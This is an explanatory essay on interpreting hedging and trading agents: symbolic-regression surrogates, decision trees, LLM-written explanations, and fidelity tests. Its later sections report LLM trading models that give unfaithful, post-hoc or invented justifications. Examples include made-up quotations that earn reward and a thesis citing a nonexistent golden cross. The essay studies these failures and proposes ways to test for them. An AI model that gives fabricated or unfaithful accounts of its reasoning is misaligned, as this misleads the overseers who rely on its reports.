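The Black-Scholes formula gives a call's price and delta from the asset's price, the strike, the time left, interest and dividend rates, and the asset's volatility (the typical size of its price swings). Future volatility is the only input nobody can observe, so traders usually run the formula backwards to find the *implied volatility*, the volatility at which the formula reproduces the option's market price. To hedge with Black-Scholes, a trader sells delta units of the asset short and recalculates delta every day from the latest implied volatility. Delta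 measures how the call's price responds to a move in the asset's price if implied volatility stays the same.

Zernikov's agent owns one call on the S&P 500 share index. If it chooses a hedge ratio of δ, its profit or loss for the day is

change in the call's price − δ × change in the index

The reward is 0.3 − 20L, where L is the day's loss after rescaling and is zero if the position gained. If the agent loses 1 on Monday and gains 1 on Tuesday, it ends where it started, but Tuesday's gain does not reduce the penalty for Monday's loss.

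The agent learns with Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), an algorithm suited to actions that can take any value in a range. One network, the actor, sets the hedge ratio. Two others, the critics, each estimate the action value of that hedge, and training shifts the actor towards hedges with higher estimates. This tends to favour hedges whose values are overestimated, so TD3 trains both critics on the lower of their two estimates.

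Zernikov trained a separate agent for each test year from 2015 to 2023. For 2022, for example, he trained the agent on data up to 2020 and used its 2021 results to choose which version to test. He never used data from an agent's test year to train or select it, an arrangement known as *walk-forward* testing. Each agent trained on 20,000 episodes of 21 trading days. The test calls start with 30 to 90 days to expiry and strikes within 15% of the index. Most of this design comes from *Empirical deep hedging* (Mikkilä and Kanniainen, 2023), which trained an agent on real option prices instead of prices generated by a model.

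### Step 1: compare the agent with a known rule

To interpret the agent's average hedge ratio of 0.455, we can compare it with the Black-Scholes hedge for the same calls on the same days, which averaged 0.492 in 2015. The table compares the agent with Black-Scholes in every test year. Variance is measured on total profit over an episode, and downside variance counts only bad outcomes.

| Year | Agent's average hedge minus Black-Scholes | Share of days with a smaller hedge | Reward per episode minus Black-Scholes | Downside variance | Ordinary variance |
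|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | 86% | 1.946 | −55% | −16% |
| 2016 | −0.035 | 96% | 1.302 | −35% | −3% |
| 2017 | −0.009 | 57% | 0.409 | −15% | +21% |
| 2018 | −0.026 | 75% | 0.523 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | −0.027 | 76% | 1.205 | −43% | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.052 | 82% | −0.498 | −49% | −1% |
| 2021 | −0.033 | 88% | 1.674 | −36% | +15% |
| 2022 | −0.045 | 93% | −1.905 | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | −0.019 | 67% | 0.095 | −15% | +69% |

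The agent hedged 2% to 10% less than Black-Scholes in every year. The gap was largest for calls with strikes well above the index and when implied volatility was high. For calls with strikes far below the index, the agent sometimes hedged more than Black-Scholes. Delta isn't among the agent's inputs, so it learned both to hedge similarly to Black-Scholes and to deviate from it.

### Step 2: find an economic reason

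When share prices fall, implied volatility usually rises, which makes every option more valuable. A call therefore tends to lose less value when the index falls than its delta implies.

Suppose the index is at 100, and a call with a strike of 100 has 60 days left and an implied volatility of 20%. Its Black-Scholes delta is 0.52, and each extra percentage point of implied volatility adds about 0.16 to its price. If the index falls by 1 and nothing else changes, the call loses about 0.52. If implied volatility also rises by 0.3 points, the call regains about 0.05, so it loses only 0.47. An owner who has shorted 0.52 units of the index then makes a small profit. But if the index rises by 1 and implied volatility falls by 0.3 points, the same hedge loses more than the call gains. Shorting 0.47 units instead would offset the change in the call's price in both cases.

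Hull and White (2017), in *Optimal delta hedging for options*, call the hedge that allows for this effect the minimum variance delta. For small moves it is

Δ + ν × Cov(dσ, dS) / Var(dS)

Here Δ is the Black-Scholes delta and ν is vega, the change in the call's price per unit of implied volatility. The fraction is the average change in implied volatility per unit rise in the index. It is negative for share indices, so the hedge is smaller than Δ.

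The agent's losses fit this account. About 41% of them came on days when the index, the call and implied volatility all fell, so volatility did not support the call's price. The largest share of the Black-Scholes losses, 42%, came on days when the index and the call rose and implied volatility fell. Compared with Black-Scholes, the agent had accepted more risk on the first kind of day in exchange for less on the second.

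The agent may instead have learned to hedge less because the S&P 500 rose in most of the years before 2022, and a hedger who shorts too little of a rising index profits from the rise. The agent's average profit was higher than that of Black-Scholes in eight of the nine test years. Zernikov describes the evidence on daily losses as diagnostic, not causal, and it can't fully separate the two explanations. One way to separate them would be to train the agent on simulated prices in which implied volatility never reacts to the index. If it still hedged less than Black-Scholes, volatility could not be the whole reason.

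### Step 3: find where it fails

If the volatility explanation is right, the agent should do badly when the index falls and implied volatility hardly responds. Those conditions held in 2022, when the index lost 19.9%. On days when the index fell, the fall lowered the average call's value by 0.520, and the change in implied volatility raised it by only 0.014.

The index and the call fell together on 54.7% of days that year. On those days, the profit on the agent's hedge covered 92% of the call's average loss, compared with 101% for Black-Scholes. The agent's hedge was about 9% smaller and recovered about 9% less. Per episode, the agent earned 5.47 less reward than Black-Scholes on these days and 3.56 more on all other days, which leaves the deficit of about 1.9.

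Other observers noticed the same odd market. The VIX index measures the cost of S&P 500 options and usually moves opposite to share prices. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Searching for Clues Behind the VIX's Very Weird Year* (2022), the two moved in the same direction 26% of the time, the most since 2006, and the VIX peaked lower than in any bear market since 1990. Derivatives specialists told Bloomberg that many investors had already sold shares and had little reason to buy protection.

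Even the VIX is too favorable a guide for the owner of one particular call, because it does not track options at a single strike. Cboe's *How Can Long Volatility Go Down When the VIX Index Goes Up?* (2022) reports that implied volatility at a fixed strike of 3,825 fell during the sell-off.

The agent could not detect the change because its four inputs include today's implied volatility but not how implied volatility has recently responded to falls in the index. This omission is the most useful part of the explanation for a risk manager, because that response is easy to monitor outside the agent.

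The problem in 2023 was different. Option prices followed the index so closely that the Black-Scholes hedge cancelled more than 99.5% of the combined variance of the call and the hedge. The agent still hedged less than Black-Scholes, which left it with some exposure to the index. This raised its ordinary variance by 69%, but only from 0.049 to about 0.083, while the variance of the call alone was 5.7. Much of the increase came from unusually large gains. A firm that wants steady results would consider that a failure, but the agent's reward does not penalize large gains.

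Zernikov repeated the training twice from different random starting points. Reward was significantly lower than with Black-Scholes in 2022 in all three runs, and ordinary variance was significantly higher in 2023. Each agent was also tested on every later year up to 2023 without retraining, giving 45 combinations of agent and year. Downside variance was lower than with Black-Scholes in 36 of them, but ordinary variance was lower in only ten. The agents' protection against bad outcomes therefore lasted better than any general reduction in risk.

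### Step 4: turn the network into a formula

Zernikov's surrogate is a formula found by *symbolic regression*, which searches for both the form of the formula and the numbers in it. Ordinary regression fits only the numbers, in a formula that a person has written down.

A typical program begins with many random formulas that combine inputs, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots. It scores them by how well they fit the data and keeps the better ones. It then makes new candidates by changing part of a formula or swapping parts between two formulas. After many rounds, it returns the best formulas at different levels of complexity. A formula's complexity is roughly the number of inputs, constants and operations it contains, so m − 1.045 has a complexity of 3.

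Zernikov searched only for a correction to the Black-Scholes delta, not for the whole hedge:

hedge = Δ + g(m, τ, σ), kept between 0 and 1

Here m is the index's forward price divided by the strike, τ is the time to expiry and σ is the implied volatility. The search starts from Δ, so it doesn't have to find Black-Scholes again. The data came from the trained network's hedges in states from the training years and in other states fixed in advance. One family of formulas approximates the network's corrections, and two other families approximate a smoothed copy of them.

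Longer formulas often fit slightly better, so choosing a formula requires a rule. Zernikov measured each formula's average distance from the agent's hedge in the validation year, the year before the test. The rule selects the least complex formula whose distance is within 10% of the smallest. For 2015, this replaced a formula of complexity 24 with one of complexity 6. The selected formulas had an average complexity of 9.6 over all years. Always choosing the closest fit would have raised this average to 16.6 and reduced the average error in the test years only from 0.021 to 0.020.

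The formula for 2016 is one of the easiest to read:

hedge = Δ + σ(eᵐ − 2.949)

At m = 1 and σ = 0.2, the correction is 0.2 × (2.718 − 2.949), or about −0.046. This would lower the hedge for the 60-day call in step 2 from 0.52 to 0.47. The table gives the correction for other calls.

| Forward price ÷ strike | Implied volatility 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.049 | −0.098 | −0.147 |
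| 1.00 | −0.023 | −0.046 | −0.069 |
| 1.05 | −0.009 | −0.018 | −0.027 |
| 1.10 | +0.006 | +0.011 | +0.017 |

The correction changes sign when the forward price is about 8% above the strike, which matches the network's tendency to hedge more on some calls with low strikes. The formulas for other years have a similar pattern. Those for 2017 and 2019 are just m − 1.045 and m − 1.063, and several others include implied volatility. The time left has little influence on the correction.

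Because the formula is so short, a risk manager can also work out its assumptions and compare them with recent market data. If the correction of −0.046 accounts only for changes in implied volatility, the formula assumes that implied volatility rises by about 0.29 points for every 1% fall in the index.

The same calculation at m = 0.90 gives 1.3 points for every 1% fall, between four and five times as much. Implied volatility can react differently at different strikes, but a gap this large is hard to believe. For a 60-day call at this value of m, the formula cuts the hedge from 0.10 to about 0.01. Perhaps the one-sided reward trained the network to leave such calls almost unhedged, or perhaps the formula is inaccurate there. Running the network on that state would show which explanation is right.

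The formula also leaves out the agent's current hedge, which should make no difference without trading costs. A developer can check whether the current hedge affects the network's output by changing only that input.

### Step 5: let the formula trade

Zernikov then traded each formula in its test year, on the same calls as the agent. On average, the formulas earned 1.131 more reward per episode than Black-Scholes, more than twice the agents' advantage of 0.528. Their average outcome in the worst 5% of episodes was also better than Black-Scholes's in eight of the nine years.

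The formulas failed in the same two years as the agents. In 2022, the formula earned 2.384 less than Black-Scholes and did even worse than the agent. In 2023, its ordinary variance was about 57% higher than that of Black-Scholes.

Zernikov tried to improve the 2022 result by fitting separate formulas for different ranges of m. With three ranges, the average distance from the agent fell slightly, from 0.012 to 0.011, but the reward was still 2.156 below that of Black-Scholes. A closer copy was unlikely to help much because the agent itself had failed.

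### Does a formula that beats the agent explain it?

Zernikov's comparisons let us calculate how much more the formula earned than the agent each year. The table starts with the year in which the formula copied the agent most closely.

| Test year | Average distance between the two hedges | Formula's reward minus agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.012 | −0.5 |
| 2021 | 0.014 | 0.0 |
| 2016 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
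| 2018 | 0.019 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 0.020 | 0.3 |
| 2015 | 0.023 | 0.5 |
| 2019 | 0.023 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 0.025 | 2.4 |
| 2017 | 0.036 | 0.8 |

The three closest copies earned about as much as the agent or less. The large gains came in years when the formula and the agent differed more, and 2020 alone accounts for nearly half of the total. An exact copy would have earned the same as the agent, so the extra reward is evidence that the formula hedges well and, if anything, that it describes the agent less accurately. Zernikov interprets the short formulas as regularising the network, meaning that they smooth away its accidental irregularities. But a supervisor who asks why the agent placed a particular order may be asking about one of those irregularities.

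The average correlation of 0.995 between the formula's hedge and the agent's is weak evidence that the formula captures the agent's correction. Both hedges are close to the Black-Scholes delta, so they would be highly correlated even if the formula got the correction wrong. It is more informative to compare the formula's average error, 0.021, with the average reduction it is supposed to explain, about 0.031. In 2017, the error was 0.036 and the average reduction only 0.009, so assuming that the agent simply followed Black-Scholes might have described it better that year.

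That the formula and the agent fail in the same years looks like stronger evidence, but a comparison with an older rule weakens it. Zernikov also tested a hedge in the style of Hull and White:

hedge = Δ + ν/(S√τ) × (a + bΔ + cΔ²)

S is the level of the index, and the coefficients a, b and c come from the previous year's data. Although this rule doesn't imitate the agent, it also earned 2.303 less than Black-Scholes in 2022, and its ordinary variance was 31% higher in 2023. Sharing the agent's bad years is therefore an easy test for a rule that corrects delta this way. But the result supports the economic explanation, since a rule built on the link between prices and volatility failed when that link weakened.

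The Hull-White rule also earned more reward than the agent in six of the nine years. Its average was 0.144 lower only because it did very badly in 2015, when its coefficients came from 2014 alone. The agent was better at limiting bad outcomes; the Hull-White rule's downside variance was 28% higher on average. A simpler rule that multiplies delta by a fixed number chosen on the previous year earned 0.341 less reward than the agent and had 57% higher downside variance. So the agent learned more than to cut delta by a fixed proportion, but a good part of what it learned was already in the hedging literature.

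The formulas are a good description of the agents' general tendency to hedge less than Black-Scholes, especially when the strike is high relative to the index. They are much less accurate about the hedge on any given day.

### One market and no trading costs

These results come from one author and one kind of option on one index. The test periods within a year don't overlap, so each year has at most twelve. The 759 test episodes in 2022 therefore cover many different calls over the same few periods. Zernikov's significance tests allow for this, but a dozen periods is still a small sample.

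Bracha, Sakowski and Michańków (2025), in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to At-the-Money S&P 500 Options Hedging*, trained another TD3 agent using S&P 500 call prices from 2004 to 2024. Repeating the five steps on that agent would test whether the same habit appears again.

The lack of trading costs matters more for anyone who wants to use the study as a model. It means the formula only has to describe how the agent responds to the market. If trading had a cost, the right hedge would also depend on the agent's current hedge, just as the example trader's best action depends on its position, and a formula in m, τ and σ alone could not describe it.

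*Deep hedging*, the general name for training neural networks to hedge, often does include trading costs. In *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions* (2026), for instance, the network takes its current hedge as an input, and training penalises trading costs, turnover and the number of trades. A developer distilling such a network would have to add the current hedge to the formula's inputs and should expect a more complicated formula, probably with a range in which the agent doesn't trade.

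### X Hedging: trees in place of the network

In *X Hedging*, Aaslund, Berge and colleagues (2026) build the hedge directly from decision trees, which avoids distillation. They use LightGBM, which, like XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small trees. Each trading day has its own ensemble (set of trees), whose only input is that day's asset price. Training adjusts one day's ensemble at a time while the others stay fixed, first from the last day back to the first and then in random order.

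In simulated markets, the trees' results were close to those of neural networks. For one call with trading costs of 0.1%, the standard deviation of the final profit was 0.00585 with trees and 0.00589 with networks. The trees also performed much better than the networks when Aaslund and colleagues cut the training data from 200,000 price paths to 20,000.

It is less clear that the trees are easy to read. Aaslund and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble is less explainable than a single tree, but they cite a study by Herm and others in which people understood the two almost equally well. As an example, they follow a price of 1.03 through one tree for the eighth of ten trading steps and get a value of 0.06. The path is easy to follow, but 0.06 is only one tree's contribution to the sum. If the option is a call with a strike of 1, the full Black-Scholes hedge would be roughly 0.8 or 0.9.

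For the 30-day hedges, the settings for the final round of training allow up to 85 trees a day, with up to 25 leaves each. Over the 29 days that have an ensemble, the maximum is nearly 62,000 leaves, almost as many as the 67,000 fitted numbers in Zernikov's network. Training can stop before it reaches these limits, but thousands of leaves for each option are still too many for anyone to read.

The model is easier to read as a set of curves. Since the price is the only input, all the trees for one day add up to a single staircase-shaped curve that gives the hedge at every price. A developer could draw the whole policy exactly in 29 small charts. Aaslund and colleagues plot such curves, slightly smoothed, for selected days next to those of the neural networks. The networks' curves are just as easy to read, so the policy is readable mainly because it has a single input, and the trees add little.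 With Zernikov's four inputs, a set of simple curves could not represent either kind of model.

The single input also leaves out the hedge the model already holds, so the model can't ignore a small difference between that hedge and the new one to save trading costs. One advantage of the trees is that a developer can count the training examples behind each leaf, so a hedger can tell when a decision rests on little data. In one tree, the counts ranged from 21 to 1,952.

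*ProtoHedge* (Faloughi, Guo and Luk, 2025) presents a readable design that does take the current hedge into account. The model stores a fixed set of example market states, or prototypes, and learns an action for each. In a new state, it takes a weighted average of these actions, giving more weight to more similar prototypes. Faloughi and colleagues report that this design reduced hedging performance by less than 0.40% in simulated markets. A decision is easy to check if one or two prototypes have most of the weight, but if the weight is spread over many, the average is as hard to follow as a sum of trees. The current hedge is also part of the state, so a new state may resemble a prototype mainly because of trades the model has already made.

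## Explanations in words, written by language models or by the agent itself

Zernikov's formulas are short, but only someone who knows option hedging can understand them. Many people who have to judge a trading agent would prefer ordinary sentences, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write) can produce them for any decision. Sometimes the language model describes another agent, such as a neural network that outputs only orders. In other systems the language model is the trader and writes its own reasons with each trade.

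### Putting a decision tree into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAgger to fit a decision tree to the agent. To explain one decision, they follow the tree from the top question down to a leaf and list the answers along the way, which form the decision path. They give this path to a language model, along with a task description, three example explanations and the agent's action, and ask for a concise explanation. The language model needs no extra training.

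The researchers tested the method on simple games, not on trading. In the main game, a medic and an engineer search twenty rooms for victims, some of them hidden under rubble. The researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the true purpose of every move. Some agents rescued victims and cleared rubble as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first.

The hardest cases are moves that fit both strategies. The table shows how often explanations by the language model GPT-4 identified the right strategy in such cases, and how often GPT-4 could then predict the agent's next action. Each figure comes from 20 explanations.

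| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Strategy, rescuing agent | Strategy, exploring agent | Next action, rescuing agent | Next action, exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Sample of past decisions | 60% | 0% | 80% | 5% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% | 80% | 30% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were rescuing people, which is what a sensible agent would do. A language model could just as easily assume that a trading agent seeks profit, which would be wrong for Zernikov's hedger.

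The path helped less with details. When an exploring agent was heading for a room several moves away, only 25% of the explanations named the right room. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted its next action only 40% of the time, because the path contains only the conditions behind the current action. Trading agents have this problem too. If the example trader buys on a signal of 9, its path is "the signal is 8 or more", which doesn't help predict when it will sell.

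The researchers also checked by hand for invented content. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the work, counts false statements of fact separately from wrong assumptions. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that, depending on the kind of situation, 0% to 15% of explanations contained invented content when GPT-4 had the path, and 12% to 60% did when it had no information about the agent's behaviour. Participants in the 2025 user study could not tell which explanations contained invented content, so readers cannot be relied on to catch it.

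### Errors from the tree and errors from the wording

Suppose the example trader is long when the signal is 5 and keeps its position. The exact three-question tree gives the path "the signal is below 8, the trader is long, the signal is 4 or more". A language model might write that the trader stayed long because it expected the price to rise. This would be a wording error, because the path includes nothing about an expected rise, and the price falls on average when the signal is 5.

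Suppose the developer fitted a tree that tests only whether the signal is 6 or more. If the trader is long on a 7, the language model might write that the trader stayed long because the signal was at least 6. That explanation matches the path through the tree, but the tree is wrong, because the real trader would not buy on a 7 if it were flat or sell on a 5 if it were long.

Zhang and colleagues try to limit tree errors by explaining a decision only when the tree chooses the same action as the agent. Their trees did so on 83% to 100% of decisions in the rescue game, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in a third game. This filter leaves the other decisions unexplained, which may be the unusual ones that people ask about. It also accepts trees that match the agent's action for the wrong reason. The one-question tree matches the example trader in 16 of its 20 states, but in four of those 16 (long on a 6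 or 7, flat on a 4 or 5), the trader's action depends on its position, which the explanation would leave out.

A developer can find errors in the wording by comparing each statement with the path. To find errors in the tree, the developer can change an input that the path mentions and check whether the agent responds as the tree predicts.

Long paths leave more room for wording errors because the language model has to choose what to mention. One path in the researchers' examples has 32 conditions, and a human expert's explanation of it uses one of them. For a tree as small as the example trader's, a fixed template that prints the conditions is safer and almost as easy to read.

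### Traders that write their own reasons

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3-4B, to recommend trades. For one stock or fund on one day, the model receives prices, technical indicators, company accounts, news, analysts' ratings and economic data. It writes an investment thesis several thousand words long and ends with one of five recommendations, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The training data cover 14 large US stocks and funds between January 2024 and May 2025.

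The trading model first learned to imitate example theses. Other models wrote the reasoning in these examples to fit recommendations that had already been made, because the commercial models that could supply good recommendations did not show their full reasoning. The researchers took a recommendation from one of OpenAI's models, had a second model propose steps that could have led to it, and had a third write those steps out.

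Reinforcement learning then rewarded three things in turn: a well-organised thesis, claims with evidence, and a recommendation that matched a label calculated from price movements. The evidence score for each bullet point is

0.4 × opinion score + 0.35 × (1 if it has a quotation) + 0.25 × (1 if it names a source)

The opinion score is 1 if the opinion is 15 to 90 words long and comes with a quotation and a source. The formula recognises quotations and sources by their formatting. It does not check that the quotation appears in the input, supports the opinion or affected the recommendation, so an opinion with a made-up quotation can still score 1.

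The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same input. The advantage of answer i is

(rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes all the text of an above-average answer more likely. If a "buy" turns out to be right, the reasons given for it become more likely too, even if they were poor.

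The published thesis on Microsoft, which uses data up to 1 May 2025, recommends buying. It looks professional, with quotations, tables and sections on the company's accounts, technical indicators, news, valuation, risks and the economy. One of its arguments is a "golden cross", when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average, which traders treat as a buy signal. But the thesis gives the 50-day average as $388.54 and the 200-day average as $411.72, so there was no golden cross. In its preliminary notes, the model also calculates Microsoft's ratio of share price to yearly earnings as 131.5, then as about 12, and finally as 47, which it calls "more reasonable". This looks more like a search for an acceptable number than a calculation the recommendation depended on, although we can't be sure from the text alone.

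An earlier version of the model was trained with rewards for form that were too strict. It produced clean headings and balanced sections, but Xiao and colleagues report that the analysis in some sections was nonsensical or missing.

Two later systems also train language models on market results. *Alpha-R1* (2025) trains the larger Qwen3-8B to select factors, with a reward based on how the selection would have performed on past data. Another language model scores the quality of the reasoning, but the paper warns that this score does not verify that the reasoning is faithful. *Trade-R1* (2026) reports that market rewards can turn models into "momentum machines" that follow recent price trends and invent justifications. To counter this, it compares the evidence, the reasoning and the decision in pairs and rewards agreement. This should catch invented facts and contradictions, but it could still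 pass a justification that cites true facts and fits the decision without having influenced it.

### Why a stated reason may not have caused the trade

When a language model writes its reasons before its decision, the reasons can affect the decision because they become part of the model's input. But the input still includes the original data, so the decision can also depend on facts missing from the stated reasons. Thousands of words of news and figures about a company nearly always contain something the model can cite to support either buying or selling.

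*Trading-R1* describes labels based on price changes over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, but its published algorithm calculates changes over the previous 3, 7 and 15 days. If the training code did the same, the model was rewarded for recognising a recent trend, whatever its written theses say about cloud computing or company accounts. There was such a trend in the Microsoft example, where the share price had risen about 17% in two weeks.

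There is still little direct evidence on trading models. For language-model agents in general, *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites work by Barez and others showing that an agent's stated plan may not determine what it does and can be a plausible justification written afterwards. The trading studies below mostly test how well an agent's words match its actions, which is a weaker test than whether the words determine the actions.

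*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that when agents wrote plans that favoured buying, they went on to forecast higher prices and place more buy orders. The link with orders was statistically very strong (t-statistics above 37). This is good evidence that the agents do what they say they will do, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the plan led to the order, because an agent that had in effect already settled on buying would also write a plan to buy.

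*LiveTradeBench* (2025) had a second language model label whether an agent's reasoning each day referred to its current position, past prices or news. These labels describe what the agent writes about, which may differ from what it uses to decide. The study also found that delaying the agents' trades reduced their performance, so the trades depended on current market information, but this result doesn't identify which information.

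Better reasoning does not guarantee better trades. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), several language models debated how to divide a portfolio. Long debates could lower returns even when the reasoning received the highest possible quality score, because the models drifted into agreeing with one another.

### Do the reasons help to predict the next trades?

A reader can test the stated reasons for an agent's trades by checking whether they help predict new trades. One group of people (or a second language model) sees the agent's past inputs, actions and reasons, and another group sees only the inputs and actions. Both groups then predict the agent's trades on new inputs. If the reasons describe what drives the agent, the first group should predict more accurately.

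The comparison with the second group is essential because a high score can be easy to get. Suppose the example trader's reasons mention only "a high signal" or "a low signal", and a reader concludes that the trader is long on signals of 6 or more and flat otherwise. The reader will predict the trader's position correctly on 80% of days, but someone who always predicts no change will be right on 70%. The first reader's mistakes all occur on signals from 4 to 7, where half of that reader's predictions are wrong.

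Passing this test does not prove that the reasons are true. In the rescue game, some agents followed a fixed route. Given a sample of such an agent's past decisions, GPT-4 detected that the agent kept moving north and south and predicted 65% of its next actions, but it never identified why the agent made them.

### Does changing the cited facts change the trade?

A more direct test is to change a fact that the trader cites, run the trader again on the altered input and see whether the trade changes. For the Microsoft thesis, one could replace the recent rise in the share price with a fall, recalculate the technical indicators, and leave the news and accounts unchanged. If the model still recommended buying but cited other facts, the rise was not necessary for the recommendation.

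The tester should also rerun the original input several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the recommendation changes in 10% of those reruns and in 12% of the runs with altered facts, the cited facts probably mattered little. They should also change facts that the trader did *not* cite. Suppose the example trader is long when the signal is 5 and explains that it kept its position because the signal was moderate. Changing the signal to 2 makes it sell, so the signal matters. But if it had started the day flat, it would have stayed flat, so the explanation left out an equally important fact, its starting position.

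A failed test can also be misleading, because changing only one of several sufficient reasons has no effect, as with the two high signals in the earlier four-day example. The tester should therefore also change the reasons together.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) describes altered scenarios of this kind, which change prices, factors or news but preserve properties such as volatility, as a way to detect leaked information. A language model may have been trained on reports of events after the date on which it is supposed to be trading. If it has learned that a share rose after that date, it can recommend buying for that reason but cite moving averages in its explanation. *Trading-R1* is worth checking this way because its test period, June to August 2024, falls within the span of its training data, although the researchers excluded those months from training.

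### A good reason for every trade

Even if every stated reason passed both tests, a reader might not understand the policy. The trader that ignores costs can truthfully explain each purchase by saying that it expects the price to rise, but no single explanation reveals that costs take most of its gross profit. The reasons for a trader's purchases and sales also leave out the days when it does nothing.

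A language model's reasons for choosing individual stocks can leave out the risk of the whole portfolio. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), language models with no special training in trading divided money among 51 US stocks every hour for 40 hours. They gave a reason for each stock but overlooked that some of the stocks move together, so a separate risk control had to cut their positions. For example, if ten stocks each have a daily volatility of 2%, an equal investment in all ten has a daily volatility of about 0.6% if they move independently, but about 1.8% if the correlation between every pair is 0.8. Separate reasons for each stock would not show this difference, even if every reason were sound.

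Xue also found that the models' plans and intended positions became less varied before large losses. When the models returned portfolio weights without reasons, the warning signs in the text could disappear, but those in the intended positions remained informative. A risk manager should monitor the positions even when the agent's explanations are fluent.

*Trading-R1* cannot take the rest of a portfolio into account, because it considers one stock at a time and its described inputs don't include the position it already holds. The researchers also acknowledge that the model is biased towards buying. They set the labels so that 47% were "buy" or "strong buy" and 15% were "sell" or "strong sell". No thesis would mention this bias; the Microsoft thesis, for example, covers cloud revenue and price momentum. To discover the bias, a reader would have to count the recommendations over many stocks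 and days, as they would for an agent that gives no reasons.

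## Testing an explanation against the agent's behaviour

An explanation that covers more than one decision also predicts what the agent will do, so a tester can compare it with the agent's actual trades. The explanation can be a tree, a formula, a policy graph or a paragraph of text, provided someone can turn it into a rule that gives an action in every state. The easiest test is to compare the rule's action with the agent's in individual states. If the rule passes, testers can let it trade by itself, first in ordinary markets and then in unfamiliar ones. Finally, people can try to predict the agent's actions using the explanation.

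### Agreement rate

The *agreement rate* is the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. Many papers call it fidelity. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, and Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, distil game-playing agents and use the same formula, which comes from an earlier method called SILVER:

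F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{π_surrogate(s) = π_agent(s)}

S is the set of test states, |S| is the number of states in it, and 1{…} equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they differ. The result can depend heavily on where the test states come from, which the formula doesn't specify.

A surrogate for the example trader might buy on a signal of 8 or more but never sell. In the states the trader visits, the surrogate is wrong only when the trader is long and the signal is 3 or less. This happens on 15% of days, so the agreement rate is 85%. When the surrogate trades by itself, it buys once and stays long. It is then wrong on every signal of 3 or less, and its agreement rate falls to 70%. A tester who can query the agent on new states should report both figures.

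Fitting the surrogate also requires choosing which states to use. Qian and Zhao used states on the borders between actions, regardless of how often the agent visits them. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, this gave 36 states, one for each pair of actions. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues instead used every state the agent visited in 1,000 episodes, so that the surrogate would reflect the agent's usual behaviour.

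A high agreement rate may also mean little if the agent usually chooses the same action. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so any surrogate could match it perfectly. Trading agents have a milder form of this problem because they often do nothing. The example trader keeps its position on 70% of days, so the rule "never trade" has an agreement rate of 70%. The same rule would score 99% for an agent that trades on one day in a hundred.

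Reporting the agreement rate separately for days when the agent trades helps show what kind of mistakes a surrogate makes. The surrogate "long if the signal is 6 or more" agrees with the example trader in 80% of states. It is right in all six states where the trader buys or sells, but in only ten of the fourteen where the trader does nothing. All four mistakes are therefore unnecessary trades, which the 80% figure alone does not show.

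If the action is a number, such as a hedge ratio, an explanation rarely predicts it exactly, so testers usually report the average distance between the predicted and actual actions. This average can hide large errors. Zernikov's formula for 2017 differed from the agent's hedge by 0.036 on average, but by more than 0.079 in one state out of twenty.

Each mistake can also be weighted by how much it costs. In the states the trader visits, the signal-only surrogate's mistakes cost 0.20 a day and the never-selling surrogate's cost 0.225. This weighting correctly ranks the signal-only surrogate higher, whereas plain agreement favoured the never-selling one. But it still understates the never-selling surrogate's losses, because that surrogate actually earns 0.45 a day less than the trader.

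### Letting the surrogate trade

In a *closed-loop test*, the surrogate trades by itself, starting each decision from the positions its own earlier actions created. The tester runs the surrogate and the agent on the same prices and compares their results.

| | Example trader | Long if the signal is 6 or more | Buys on 8 or more, never sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the trader's states | | 80% | 85% |
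| Agreement in its own states | | 80% | 70% |
| Trades per 100 days | 30 | 50 | 0 after the first purchase |
| Average holding time | 3.3 days | 2 days | No end |
| Daily profit before costs | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Daily profit after costs | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |

The signal-only surrogate's turnover and holding times show that it follows a different strategy from the trader's, which a tester who looked only at profit before costs would mistake for an improvement. Its drawdowns (falls from the account's highest level so far) are also about twice as deep, according to a standard approximation that divides the variance of daily profit by twice the mean daily profit to estimate the average drawdown.

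A better fit would not help, because no rule that uses only the day's signal does better. The profit falls to 0.24 if we raise the threshold from 6 to 7, and to 0.21 if we raise it to 8. So if a surrogate has a respectable agreement rate but trades far too often, the tester should check whether the surrogate's inputs include the agent's position.

Published results show the same mismatch between agreement and performance. On a task of landing a simulated spacecraft, Qian and colleagues distilled one agent into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, the same kind of model as EXPLAIN's surrogate. The tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. In Qian and Zhao's experiments, one surrogate with 82.9% agreement played badly, while another with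 54.7% agreement outperformed the agent.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a surrogate to replace the agent, but a surrogate meant to explain the agent should earn neither much less nor much more than it does, since one that earns more may have left out the agent's faults. A tester should also compare trading habits, not only earnings.

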